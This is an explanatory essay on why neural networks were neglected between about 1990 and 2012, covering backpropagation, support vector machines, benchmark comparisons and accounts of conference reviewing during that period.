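# Neglect of neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s as a cause of their late success

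## What happened to neural networks between 1990 and 2012?

A neural network is a computer model in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. It learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote in advance. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but the ideas behind them are much older than their success. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, count three waves of enthusiasm, in the 1950s and 1960s, in the 1980s and 1990s, and from the 2000s on. They acknowledge that researchers developed almost all the basic ideas during the second wave. For ten to fifteen years after that wave, most people in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, worked on something else. This neglect may have delayed progress by years, or neural networks may have had to wait anyway for faster computers or more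 examples to learn from.

### How a network reads a digit

In 1989 Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to recognize handwritten digits from zip codes on real US mail. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes how they shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels, so the network received 256 numbers representing shades of gray. The network returned ten numbers, one for each possible digit, and its answer was the digit with the largest number.

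A neural network has layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training changes only the weights, which start out random and give useless answers. It corrects them slightly after each example or small batch of examples.

It is hard to know which of thousands of weights to correct, and in which direction. Backpropagation works this out layer by layer, from the last to the first. Suppose the image shows a 2, and the output unit for 2 gives 0.3 where the target is 1. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, here ½(0.3 − 1)² = 0.245. The slope of that error with respect to the output is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so raising the output lowers the error. One connection into that unit has a weight of 0.4 and comes from a unit in the layer below whose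 value is 0.5. Ignoring the fixed curve, the slope of the error with respect to this weight is 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.35. Training therefore raises the weight, say by a tenth of 0.35, to 0.435.

The last product is the slope with respect to the lower unit's own value, 0.4 × (−0.7) = −0.28. Adding the corresponding slopes for the other nine output units shows how the total error depends on that lower unit, which is all you need to repeat the procedure one layer further down. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the whole procedure as an application of the chain rule from calculus. The backward pass takes only about as much computing as the forward one.

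LeCun's digit reader was also a convolutional network, in which a small filter, here 5 by 5 pixels, slides across the image and responds wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as a short slanting stroke. Because the same stroke can be useful to detect anywhere in the image, the filter uses the same 25 weights and one constant at all 576 positions. If each position had its own weight for every one of the 256 pixels, detecting that stroke would take about 147,000 weights instead of 26. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights to learn. LeCun and colleagues thought this reduction was essential, because a fully connected network would have had far too many weights to work well on digits it had not seen before.

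The network trained on 9,840 digits, most of them handwritten, in 30 passes that took about three days on a Sun workstation. It misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 new digits. About half of those errors came from software that had separated the digits badly beforehand.

### From backpropagation to AlexNet

Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, traces backpropagation to work in the early 1960s and credits the first explicit, efficient description to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the method to them in 1981. The best-known date is 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation and set off the second wave of neural network research.

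The digit reader followed in 1989. Isabelle Guyon, who joined Bell Labs around that time, recalled in KDnuggets' *Data Mining History* (2016) that "everybody was working on multi-layer Perceptrons", a type of layered neural network. The rival method was developed in the same building. Guyon shared an office with Vladimir Vapnik and was married to Bernhard Boser, who had co-written the digit-reader paper and was making special hardware for neural networks. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) introduced what became the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended it to data that no boundary separates perfectly. The SVM's inventors therefore knew about neural networks, though this doesn't explain why researchers moved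 from one method to the other.

Interest in neural networks faded from the mid-1990s. According to the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, the machine-learning community had largely abandoned them by the end of the decade, and researchers in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. The three had a stake in this account, since they were among the researchers being ignored and wrote after neural networks had succeeded. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with less at stake, took a Princeton course on AI in the fall of 2008. He recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that both the lecture and the textbook gave the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

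Neural networks lost share and standing in this period, but work on them never stopped. Schmidhuber agrees that SVMs and other non-neural methods dominated practical pattern recognition in the decade around 2000, but he also lists two neural network successes from 2003. One network won a contest on selecting useful features from data, and a convolutional network set a record on a standard test of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.4%.

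The revival began around 2006. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, found that they could train deeper networks one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to reconstruct its input without labels, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. The expression "deep learning" dates from this work. In 2009 a network of this kind broke a record on a small-vocabulary speech recognition benchmark, and by 2012 networks developed from it were running on Android phones.

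Computer vision turned to neural networks more abruptly. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) notes that a Swiss group's convolutional network won four image-recognition contests in 2011 but did not change the field, because the datasets were small. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, also a convolutional network, in the contest based on ImageNet, a very large set of labeled photographs. The correct label was among its five best guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner, an SVM. AlexNet did change the field. Hsu reports that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before it, and almost all of them did afterwards.

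### How long was the delay?

The invention-to-payoff lag is the number of years between a method's publication and its first large practical success. It depends heavily on which invention and which success one chooses. Banks were already using LeCun's networks to process checks by the mid-1990s, which was a practical success by any ordinary standard.

| Starting point | Years to check reading (about 1995) | Years to AlexNet and phone speech recognition (2012) |
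|---|---|---|
| First efficient description of backpropagation, 1970 | 25 | 42 |
| First convolutional network, not trained by backpropagation, 1979 | 16 | 33 |
| Paper that popularized backpropagation, 1986 | 9 | 26 |
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation, 1989 | 6 | 23 |

The delay can be put at anywhere from 42 years, which makes the field look scandalous, to 6, which makes it look healthy, depending on what counts as the invention. If the invention is the complete recipe, the delay shrinks to about a year. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, mentions two novelties in AlexNet: the rectified linear unit, a simpler fixed curve that made learning faster, and dropout, a way to stop a network from memorizing its training examples. Bengio's group showed only in 2011 how much the rectified linear unit helped with deep networks.

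The fairest single figure for the delay is probably the 23 years from the 1989 digit reader to AlexNet. Bengio and colleagues call AlexNet basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for years, so its design already existed in 1989, but AlexNet was far larger. The 1989 network had 2,578 adjustable weights, a later one that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000, and AlexNet had 60 million.

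A long lag between a method's invention and its success is also weak evidence that researchers were wrong to neglect it. By Guyon's account, Vapnik's first margin algorithm dates from the 1960s, so the support vector machine (SVM) took roughly three decades to become popular.

### Four candidate causes

Increased computing power is an obvious possible explanation for the late success of neural networks. In a survey, Schmidhuber estimates that the graphics-card machines of 2014 were a million times as powerful as an early-1990s desktop. He also reports that in 2010 a group set a record error rate of 0.35% on the handwritten-digit test using plain backpropagation on a graphics card. They used neither convolution nor layer-by-layer pre-training, though they did enlarge the training set with distorted copies of the digits. Since the algorithm was decades old, Schmidhuber took this to suggest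 that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms. Recognizing digits is an easy problem, however, and it is not clear whether the same was true of harder ones.

The digit reader had fewer than ten thousand labeled examples, meaning examples with the right answer attached, while the ImageNet contest supplied 1.4 million. A network with millions of weights and few examples tends to memorize them and fail on anything new. LeCun, who had as much reason as anyone to complain of neglect, told Communications of the ACM that layer-by-layer training works very well with very fast machines and very large datasets, and that researchers had only recently gained access to both.

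Researchers did lack know-how, meaning the training tricks and design choices that improve a network on the same machine. Sepp Hochreiter showed in a 1991 thesis that the error signal in a typical deep network shrinks or explodes exponentially as it travels back through the layers. If each layer passes on a quarter of the signal, eight layers pass on about one part in 65,000, and the lowest weights hardly learn. Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, attributed the fall from favor to the shortage of labels and the difficulty of optimizing the weights, and did not mention fashion. Yet layer-by-layer training, which revived the field, later turned out to be necessary only for small datasets.

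The remaining factor is researcher attention, meaning how many people worked on neural networks and how much money and how many students they had. In *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, 2016), Bengio recalled that negative attitudes in the mid-2000s made it difficult to publish such work and even to persuade graduate students to do it. Yuille and Liu attribute the rise and fall of the waves of neural network research partly to intellectual fashion, and suspect that progress would be faster if researchers resisted it. But Bengio, like most of those who cite neglect, also cites other causes. In the same article, he names graphics processors and large labeled datasets as the two crucial factors in the later success.

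The causes are hard to separate because they affect one another. Many researchers avoided neural networks because they expected training to get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Bengio and LeCun both report that this is rarely a serious problem in large networks, but in the 1990s hardly anyone had enough computing power to train one. The belief may therefore have been reasonable for the networks people could train. If so, slow computers helped sustain the doubt that kept researchers away. Neglect also affected the other causes, since a field with few researchers will have fewer people to find tricks and collect datasets.

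### A test for neglect

An approach is neglected when it gets fewer researchers, papers and funds than its prospects justified on the evidence of the time. Such neglect delayed the success of neural networks only if more people working on them in a given year would have brought it sooner. That could have happened only if the other inputs were already available at a price someone could have paid, or if the extra people could have produced them. What buyers could afford varied widely. A national laboratory in 1995 could buy computing that no graduate student could, whereas Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in a bedroom.

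Some invented dates show how the test works. Suppose that fast enough computing became affordable in 2004, enough labeled images became available in 2007 and the necessary tricks in 2011, and that success followed at once. If only the tricks had been available in 1990, success would have come in 2007, four years early. Having only the computing or only the images in 1990 would have saved no time. Having all three would have saved 21 years. The separate savings add up to 4 of those 21 years, and the other 17 could have been saved only by having at least two of the three early.

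Shares of credit for the success, by contrast, add up to 300%. That success would not have happened if the computers, the images or the tricks had been missing, so each gets 100% of the credit. Shares of blame for the delay need not add up to 100% either.

In the hypothetical case, if extra researchers could only have helped by finding the tricks sooner, neural networks would have succeeded at most four years earlier, in 2007. If the researchers would also have gathered the images sooner, success could have come as early as 2004. However enthusiastic researchers were about neural networks, it could not have come before 2004 unless someone richer had paid for the computing.

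A commenter on Lee's article argued that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them. That is a fair defense of the researchers who stayed away from neural networks, given the evidence they had, but it does not show whether somebody could have combined the components in 2005.

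## Why did researchers prefer support vector machines?

Many of the researchers who gave up neural networks in the 1990s thought support vector machines (SVMs) were better. In a video lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton lists the advantages they saw: SVMs worked well, needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. Hinton thinks they misjudged neural networks, but these advantages were real and follow from how an SVM works.

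### The widest margin

If examples are drawn as points on a sheet of paper and a straight line can separate the two classes, many other lines usually can too. An SVM chooses the line with the widest empty strip around it, because a new point that lands a little away from the old ones will then probably still be on the correct side.

The line consists of the points x where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x means multiplying each weight by the matching coordinate and adding up the products. Each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If you scale w and b so that w·x + b equals +1 or −1 at the nearest points, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest strip therefore goes with the shortest w. Real classes often overlap, so the full problem allows violations at a price:

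minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

The number ξᵢ measures how far example i is past its edge of the strip, and the user chooses C, which sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

This is a convex quadratic program. The quantity to minimize is shaped like a bowl and the constraints are linear, so any local minimum is also a global one. Two laboratories using the same data and C will get the same classifier. Only the support vectors, the examples on the edge of the strip or over it, affect where the line goes, so you could delete all the others and retrain without moving it.

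### The kernel trick

In most tasks, a straight line cannot separate the classes. For example, if the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in the positive class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are in the negative class, no straight line separates the two. The product of the coordinates does, since it is +1 for both positive points and −1 for both negative ones. A classifier that received this product as an extra input could easily separate the classes.

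With images there are too many products to compute. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 3 × 10²⁰ different products of nine pixels. The kernel trick gets around this. To solve the quadratic program, the computer needs only the dot products between pairs of examples, and a function called a kernel gives the dot products of the extended inputs directly. For two coordinates, squaring the ordinary dot product is enough:

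(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

This is what you would get by expanding each point into the three features x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂² and then taking the dot product. For the four points above, the solution gives each point a weight of 1/8, with the sign of its class. To classify the new point (2, ½), the computer compares it with all four. The kernel values are 6.25 for each positive point and 2.25 for each negative one, so the output is (6.25 + 6.25 − 2.25 − 2.25)/8 = 1, and the point is classified as positive. The output always equals x₁x₂, the product we wanted, even though we never gave the computer that product as an input.

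Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ²). It equals 1 when the examples x and z are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them increases, at a rate that depends on σ.

The kernel trick dated from the 1960s. Vapnik had wanted to add the products as inputs, and Guyon proposed using a kernel instead. She recalls in KDnuggets that Vapnik resisted at first because the kernel's inventors had belonged to a competing team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

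### The guarantees

A classifier with 3 × 10²⁰ features ought to memorize its training examples and fail on new ones. The SVM's theory explained why it need not. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give the general result as

test error − training error ≈ k(h/P)^α

where P is the number of training examples, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The capacity h measures, roughly, how complicated a pattern the classifier could fit. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples will halve the gap. For a classifier with a wide margin, h is at most about (R/M)², where R is the radius of a ball that holds all the data and M is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. The number of features does not appear in that limit, which is why an SVM can afford so many of them.

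Cortes and Vapnik's 1995 paper also contains a guarantee that needs hardly any mathematics. Suppose you remove one training example, train on the rest, and test the classifier on the example you removed. If that example was not a support vector, the boundary has not moved and the classifier gets it right. Repeating this for every example therefore produces no more errors than there are support vectors. If 300 of 10,000 examples are support vectors, the expected error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about 3%.

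Neural networks had much looser guarantees, and their training problem was not shaped like a bowl. In a 2007 talk, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun illustrated this with a tiny network that has one input, one middle unit and one output, and should return whatever number it receives. Leaving out the fixed curve, the output is the input times two weights. The network works perfectly when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and the output is always 0. In a bowl, the point halfway between two lowest points would be just as low. A network with thousands of weights has many separate valleys, some possibly much worse than others, and the random starting weights influence which one it ends up in.

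The user of a network also had to choose the number of layers, the units in each, the connections between them, the size of the training steps and when to stop. The user of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel chose σ and C, and could simply try a grid of values. People often complained that only LeCun could get convolutional networks to work. LeCun rejected this in his slides, citing Mike O'Neill, who had posted a convolutional network on a website for programmers.

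### What the digit benchmark showed

The best-known test was MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers could improve their results by also training on distorted copies of the digits. *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, 1996) introduced a way to do this for SVMs that took little computation because it copied only the support vectors. Later authors called the result a virtual SVM. The error rates below come from LeCun's running list of results, *MNIST handwritten digit database*, and from *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007).

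| Classifier | Distorted copies | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one layer of 800 units between input and output | none | 1.60% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | none | 1.40% |
| Convolutional network, 1998 | none | 0.95% |
| Same convolutional network, trained for longer | none | 0.80% |
| Virtual SVM, 1998 | yes | 0.80% |
| Virtual SVM, DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002 | shifted by one pixel | 0.68% |
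| Same, with slanted digits straightened | shifted by two pixels | 0.56% |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | warped as if on rubber | 0.40% |

Without distorted copies of the training images, the SVM made slightly fewer errors than an ordinary neural network but more than a convolutional one. When the training set included distorted copies, Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf's SVM had the lowest error reported by 2002, and the next year a convolutional network misclassified 16 fewer of the 10,000 test digits. The results available around 2000 didn't show that either approach was hopeless.

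Bengio and LeCun's table understates the SVM's accuracy. It lists DeCoste and Schölkopf's error rate as 0.80%. The chapter leaves out results on straightened digits, which explains why their 0.56% is missing, but LeCun's list gives them 0.68% without straightening. However, *Handwritten Digit Classification* (2009) calls SVMs of this kind impractical because comparing each new digit with a large number of stored ones takes so much computing.

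### The Jackel–Vapnik bets

Larry Jackel ran the Bell Labs group where both methods developed. In 1995 he and Vapnik made two bets, whose terms Hinton gives in his lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

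Each man lost the bet he had proposed. No such theory existed in 2000, and in 2007 Bengio and LeCun listed networks in commercial use for reading checks, recognizing handwriting on tablet computers and detecting faces. The first bet is more revealing because it assumed that big networks worked on large datasets. The disagreement was about whether anyone could explain why, and how much that mattered. LeCun thought it mattered less than his colleagues did. He later argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He was replying to a critic who had compared machine learning to alchemy.

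### Bengio and LeCun's dissent

In a chapter for a book about kernel methods, Bengio and LeCun called kernel machines "little more than souped-up template matchers". An SVM with a Gaussian kernel compares a new image with stored training images, pixel by pixel, and adds up the weighted scores. Pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, because a U and an O in the same place share more pixels than two U's a few pixels apart. The SVM therefore needs stored examples of the U in many positions, sizes and styles.

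They backed this up with theorems. Along any straight line, a sum of k Gaussians of equal width can change sign at most 2k times. If a line crosses the true boundary between two classes 19 times, the SVM needs at least 10 Gaussians, and so at least 10 training examples, to reproduce those crossings. This holds even if the boundary is a sine wave with a short formula. Parity, the problem of deciding whether an even number of d inputs are switched on, requires at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians if they are centered on possible inputs, which is 524,288 for 20 inputs. The four-point example above is parity with two inputs, and it was easy because the kernel happened to contain the right product, which in general nobody knows in advance.

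Something similar happens with images. Suppose an object consists of two small parts, each of which can appear in any of 1,000 positions. Matching whole images requires a million templates, one for each combination of positions. A network that detects each part separately needs 2,000 local detectors, and a convolutional network can reuse the same few weights for all of them.

Vapnik, by contrast, credited his theory with overcoming the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of training examples needed as the number of input variables increases. The two claims are compatible because Vapnik's bounds limit the gap between training error and test error without ensuring that either is low. A wide-margin SVM can still have high training and test error if its kernel does not suit the task.

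Bengio and LeCun thought their colleagues overvalued convexity, because convex optimization finds the best setting within a family of classifiers, which is little help if the whole family is unsuitable. In a 2007 talk, LeCun described an epidemic of "convexivitis" at NIPS, the field's main conference, and noted that researchers in speech and handwriting recognition used non-convex models because they worked better. The convex optimization used to train SVMs was also slow on large datasets. With most methods, training time grew at least with the square of the number of examples, so ten times the data took at least a hundred times as long.

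Their best evidence was NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, with half the toys used for training and half for testing. On a version with 291,600 training images, cluttered backgrounds and shifted objects, the SVM misclassified 43.3% of the test images and a convolutional network 7.2%. The network also took about half as much computing to train and roughly a fiftieth as much to run. Only about 5% of the training images were support vectors, so the guarantee based on counting them would have suggested a much lower error rate for the SVM. That guarantee assumes new examples come from the same source as the old ones, but the test images showed different toys.

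The comparison favored the network in one respect, because both methods received raw pixels, whereas most people who used SVMs for vision first computed hand-designed features. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that such features help, but objected to the labor of designing them again for each new task. Their best result, 5.9%, came from replacing the last layer of the trained network with an SVM, so the SVM did well once a network had learned its features. The theorems also leave open whether a much simpler boundary would be nearly as accurate, and whether training will find a compact deep network even when one exists.

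### What later theory found

Later work helped to explain why local minima rarely trap large networks, which LeCun and his co-authors had called "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" in 1998. They reported a conjecture that a network larger than its task needs has extra directions that lead out of local minima. A point where the error is flat is a local minimum only if the error curves upward in every direction, and with a million weights there is usually some direction that leads down. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review reports that large networks have enormous numbers of flat points that are not minima, and that almost all the flat points where training might get stuck have similar errors, so it hardly matters which one the network reaches. However, LeCun's talk describes training as unreliable when a network is only just big enough for its task.

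Theorists have been slower to explain why a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. LeCun's slides already include an example, a convolutional network that got 0.01% of its training digits wrong and 0.70% of the test digits. In *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc*, notes he has kept since about 2001, the statistician Cosma Shalizi counts this among the important things about machine learning that "we do not yet understand". He cites Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who showed that networks that generalize well can also memorize random data. The capacity h of such networks is so large that the formula for the gap gives no useful limit.

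This puzzle may not be special to neural networks. Shalizi points to work by Mikhail Belkin that studies it in other models and draws on earlier theory about margins. SVMs could already generalize with far more features than examples. LeCun took this lesson from them and advised making a network much larger than necessary, then restraining its weights.

### Was the preference reasonable around 2000?

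Many statisticians were unimpressed by neural networks, which they saw as one kind of nonlinear model among many, described in unusual terms. *A statistical perspective on data mining* notes that neural networks had acquired their methods and terms largely independently of statistics. A sceptic could fairly ask why anyone should accept a model with so many settings and no assurance of finding the best fit when an SVM did about as well. Bengio and LeCun acknowledge that until shortly before 2007, studies often found deeper networks no better than those with one or two layers between input and output, and frequently worse. They also point out that a network with a single, enormous middle layer can turn into a kernel machine, so the sceptic gave up little by using a kernel machine such as an SVM instead.

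Hinton agrees with part of this argument. He thinks it makes sense to try an SVM on data with fewer than about a hundred inputs, a lot of noise and fairly simple structure. Many problems in 2000 were like that, and an SVM was probably the right choice for someone with a few thousand examples and no special experience of neural networks.

The case for giving up on neural networks in vision was much weaker. Convolutional networks matched the best SVMs on digits, and one from LeCun's group was reading millions of checks a day. People who had trained large networks were already reporting that local minima did little harm. The SVM's guarantees were real, but they could not show which method would do better on harder images, and nobody had yet run a large comparison like NORB. On that evidence, it was reasonable for most researchers to work on SVMs, but not for almost all of them to do so. By 2007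 the NORB results had been published, and they gave anyone working on object recognition from raw images good reason to reconsider.

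## Were neural network papers kept out of the main conferences?

Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at a few yearly conferences, which reject most submissions. A student without papers at these conferences will struggle to find a job in the field. If reviewers in the 2000s rejected neural network papers because of their subject, they may have kept people away from neural networks even after comparisons like NORB had shown what the networks could do. LeCun and others say this happened. There is some evidence for it, but less than one might expect from how often people tell the story.

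### The NIPS 2000 correlation

The main statistical evidence is a short passage in a 2003 paper about handwritten digits, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that the organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) had pointed out that submissions in 2000 with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles that mentioned SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods (the last two are tools for reasoning with probabilities) were positively correlated with acceptance.

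There is no particular reason to doubt the report. Patrice Simard had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, but John Platt had invented a popular algorithm for training SVMs, so the complaint didn't come only from the neural network side. However, they were repeating what the organizers had said and gave no figures, so the correlation could have been weak or strong.

Even a large correlation would not show that reviewers were prejudiced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers ignore a paper's subject and accept 40% of papers by established researchers and 10% of papers by newcomers. Of 100 papers on neural networks, 20 come from established researchers and 80 from newcomers. Reviewers accept 8 from each group, or 16 in all. Of 100 papers on SVMs, 80 come from established researchers and 20 from newcomers. Reviewers accept 32 and 2, or 34 in all, which is more than twice as many as for neural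 networks, even though they are not prejudiced against either subject.

Something like this may have happened in 2000, because many of the strongest researchers had moved to other subjects, including LeCun, the best-known advocate of convolutional networks. In March 2026 he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a series of interviews with pioneers of the field, that he spent about five years from the mid-1990s on compressing scanned documents for the internet. He had lost the check-reading project when AT&T split up, and he decided that his new research group would not work on neural networks. He returned to them only in 2002, so he was probably not sending NIPS much about convolutional networks in 2000.

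Reviewers may also have preferred competing methods. Thomas Dietterich, a former executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, told Mitchell that the years around 2000 felt like a peak. Researchers had SVMs, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and ensembles, which average the answers of many classifiers and improved almost anything people tried them on. A paper on a fifteen-year-old method had to compete with all of these for a limited number of conference places.

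The correlation could equally understate the problem. An author who knew the term was unpopular could leave it out of the title, and the paper would then be counted with papers on other methods. Counting the titles in the proceedings year by year would show when authors dropped the term, but not whether reviewers disliked it, because the proceedings list only accepted papers. It would be more useful to know what became of those papers. If reviewers demanded more of neural network papers, the accepted ones should have been better on average than the accepted SVM papers. Citations might show this, but they also depend on what is fashionable.

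Simard and colleagues thought research on neural networks had slowed because people believed that training them required "arcane black magic". They also thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were complicated to program, and they proposed a simpler recipe. They did not blame reviewers for the decline.

### What the researchers remember

LeCun at least partly blames reviewers. He says Bayesian networks and SVMs displaced neural networks in the late 1990s and made them a "topic of mockery". Conferences, he says, rejected most papers on them because nobody wanted to hear about the subject. He also says that he, Hinton and Bengio adopted the name "deep learning" partly to escape the ridicule.

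*Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post by a researcher with a paper in that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), independently supports the existence of the stigma. It notes that people were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural" instead of "deep learning". ICML had four sessions on neural networks that year. The stigma had evidently faded in machine learning before AlexNet.

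But researchers are not very good at telling which words count against them. In the comments on *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, a blog post about a debate at the conference, a reply evidently by LeCun lists "bad words" that prejudice reviewers. The list includes "neural", but also "Bayesian", even though Bayesian networks were among the subjects that had done well in 2000. It also includes "frequentist", which describes the rival school of statistics. These words cover so much of the field that they are unlikely to have all hurt a paper's chances.

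The clearest refusal LeCun describes came in 2007, when the NIPS organizers turned down an official workshop on deep learning that he and his colleagues had proposed. LeCun's group held it anyway, alongside the conference, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). He calls it a pirate workshop and says that hundreds of people came. He does not give the organizers' reasons, and conferences refuse workshops for many reasons. If the attendance was close to what he remembers, though, the organizers had badly misjudged what their participants wanted to hear.

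LeCun dates the improvement to about then, when enough people were interested for a paper on neural networks to go to reviewers who knew something about them. This part of his account does not require reviewers to have been hostile. If 2% of reviewers understand a method and a paper gets three reviewers at random, the chance that at least one of them understands it is about 6%. If 20% understand it, the chance is 49%. Committees try to match papers to experts, so the real odds are better, but they cannot assign experts they do not have. A field may therefore get poor reviews just because few people work in it, and those reviews help to keep it small.

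In his own interview with Mitchell, Hinton puts more emphasis on the lack of data and computing power. He says this was the main problem, though he and his colleagues did not realize it at the time, and that "you couldn't convince anybody when computers were slow". Vision researchers told them that reading digits was not real vision and that the method would never work on high-resolution photographs. Two of his most vigorous opponents, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, had asked for a demonstration on real images, and he recalls that they admitted he had been right when AlexNet worked on photographs. Within about a year Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's.

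The men telling these stories went on to win the Turing Award. Someone whose rejected idea was bad has little reason to bring it up forty years later, and no interviewer would ask. So we hear about the reviewers' mistakes and almost never about the times they were right. To judge the reviewers fairly, we would have to look at everything they rejected, including the ideas that failed.

Some of the reviewers' doubts about deep learning may have been correct. LeCun says that his circle was obsessed with layer-by-layer training without labels, which better units, proper normalization and a few other tricks later made unnecessary. A reviewer who asked in 2008 whether this pre-training was needed would have raised a fair question. Hinton could be wrong too. In the 1980s he withdrew as an author of the book that made backpropagation famous because he thought the Boltzmann machine, another kind of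 network, was a much better idea.

### LeCun's letter to CVPR

The most detailed account concerns a paper that LeCun's group submitted in 2011 to the 2012 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). It described a convolutional network that labeled every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belonged to, such as road, tree or building. LeCun recalls that the network matched or beat the best published accuracy and was fifty times as fast as the runner-up. All three reviews were extremely negative. One objection was that features could be designed by hand, so there was no need to learn them. Mostly, he says, the reviewers did not believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well.

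LeCun wrote to Serge Belongie, a program chair of CVPR. He did not expect this to change anything, because he had been one himself and knew how little a chair could do. He wrote that there was no point in machine learning researchers submitting papers to a conference where nobody understood them, and that he would tell his students not to bother.

His description fits *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which he co-authored. It went online in February 2012, and ICML accepted it for its meeting in Edinburgh that June. A longer treatment by the same four authors, *Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2013), appeared in a leading journal. CVPR also met in June 2012, so the bad reviews delayed the paper's appearance at a conference by about a week. But the paper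 missed the CVPR audience, who might have learned something new from it, and went to people at ICML who already had several neural network sessions a year to go to.

This is better evidence than the general complaints, because LeCun remembers what the reviewers wrote and other experts soon accepted the paper. The objection about features would have applied to almost any neural network paper. It was more reasonable than it sounds today, because in 2011 the best systems for recognizing objects in photographs used hand-designed features, and LeCun's group had only a couple of thousand labeled images to support its case. Still, reviewers who doubted the result could have asked for the code or for another test. If LeCun's account is right, they instead treated their unfamiliarity with the method as a reason to reject the paper.

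LeCun's account of a workshop in Florence a few months later suggests that ignorance of convolutional networks was indeed widespread. Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a packed room without explaining what a convolutional network was, because he assumed everyone knew, but LeCun thinks only a handful of people did.

### How much does a rejection prove?

Conferences reject most papers, including many good ones. CVPR accepted 438 of the 1,677 papers it reviewed in 2011, or about 26%, according to the organizers' figures reproduced in *CVPR 2011 Papers*. At that rate, a laboratory that submits five average papers has a 22% chance of having all five rejected, and its members might well conclude that the reviewers were biased against them.

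Chance also plays a large part in the decisions. In 2014 the program chairs of NIPS, Neil Lawrence and the SVM pioneer Corinna Cortes, had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 62. The conference, by then renamed NeurIPS, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

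These experiments came later, when the conference was much larger. Dietterich recalls that around the time SVMs were taking over, a NIPS poster session had perhaps eighty posters, and the whole program committee would meet in a hotel to discuss every submission. Such a committee may have been more consistent, but a few people with similar tastes could also have made the same mistake repeatedly.

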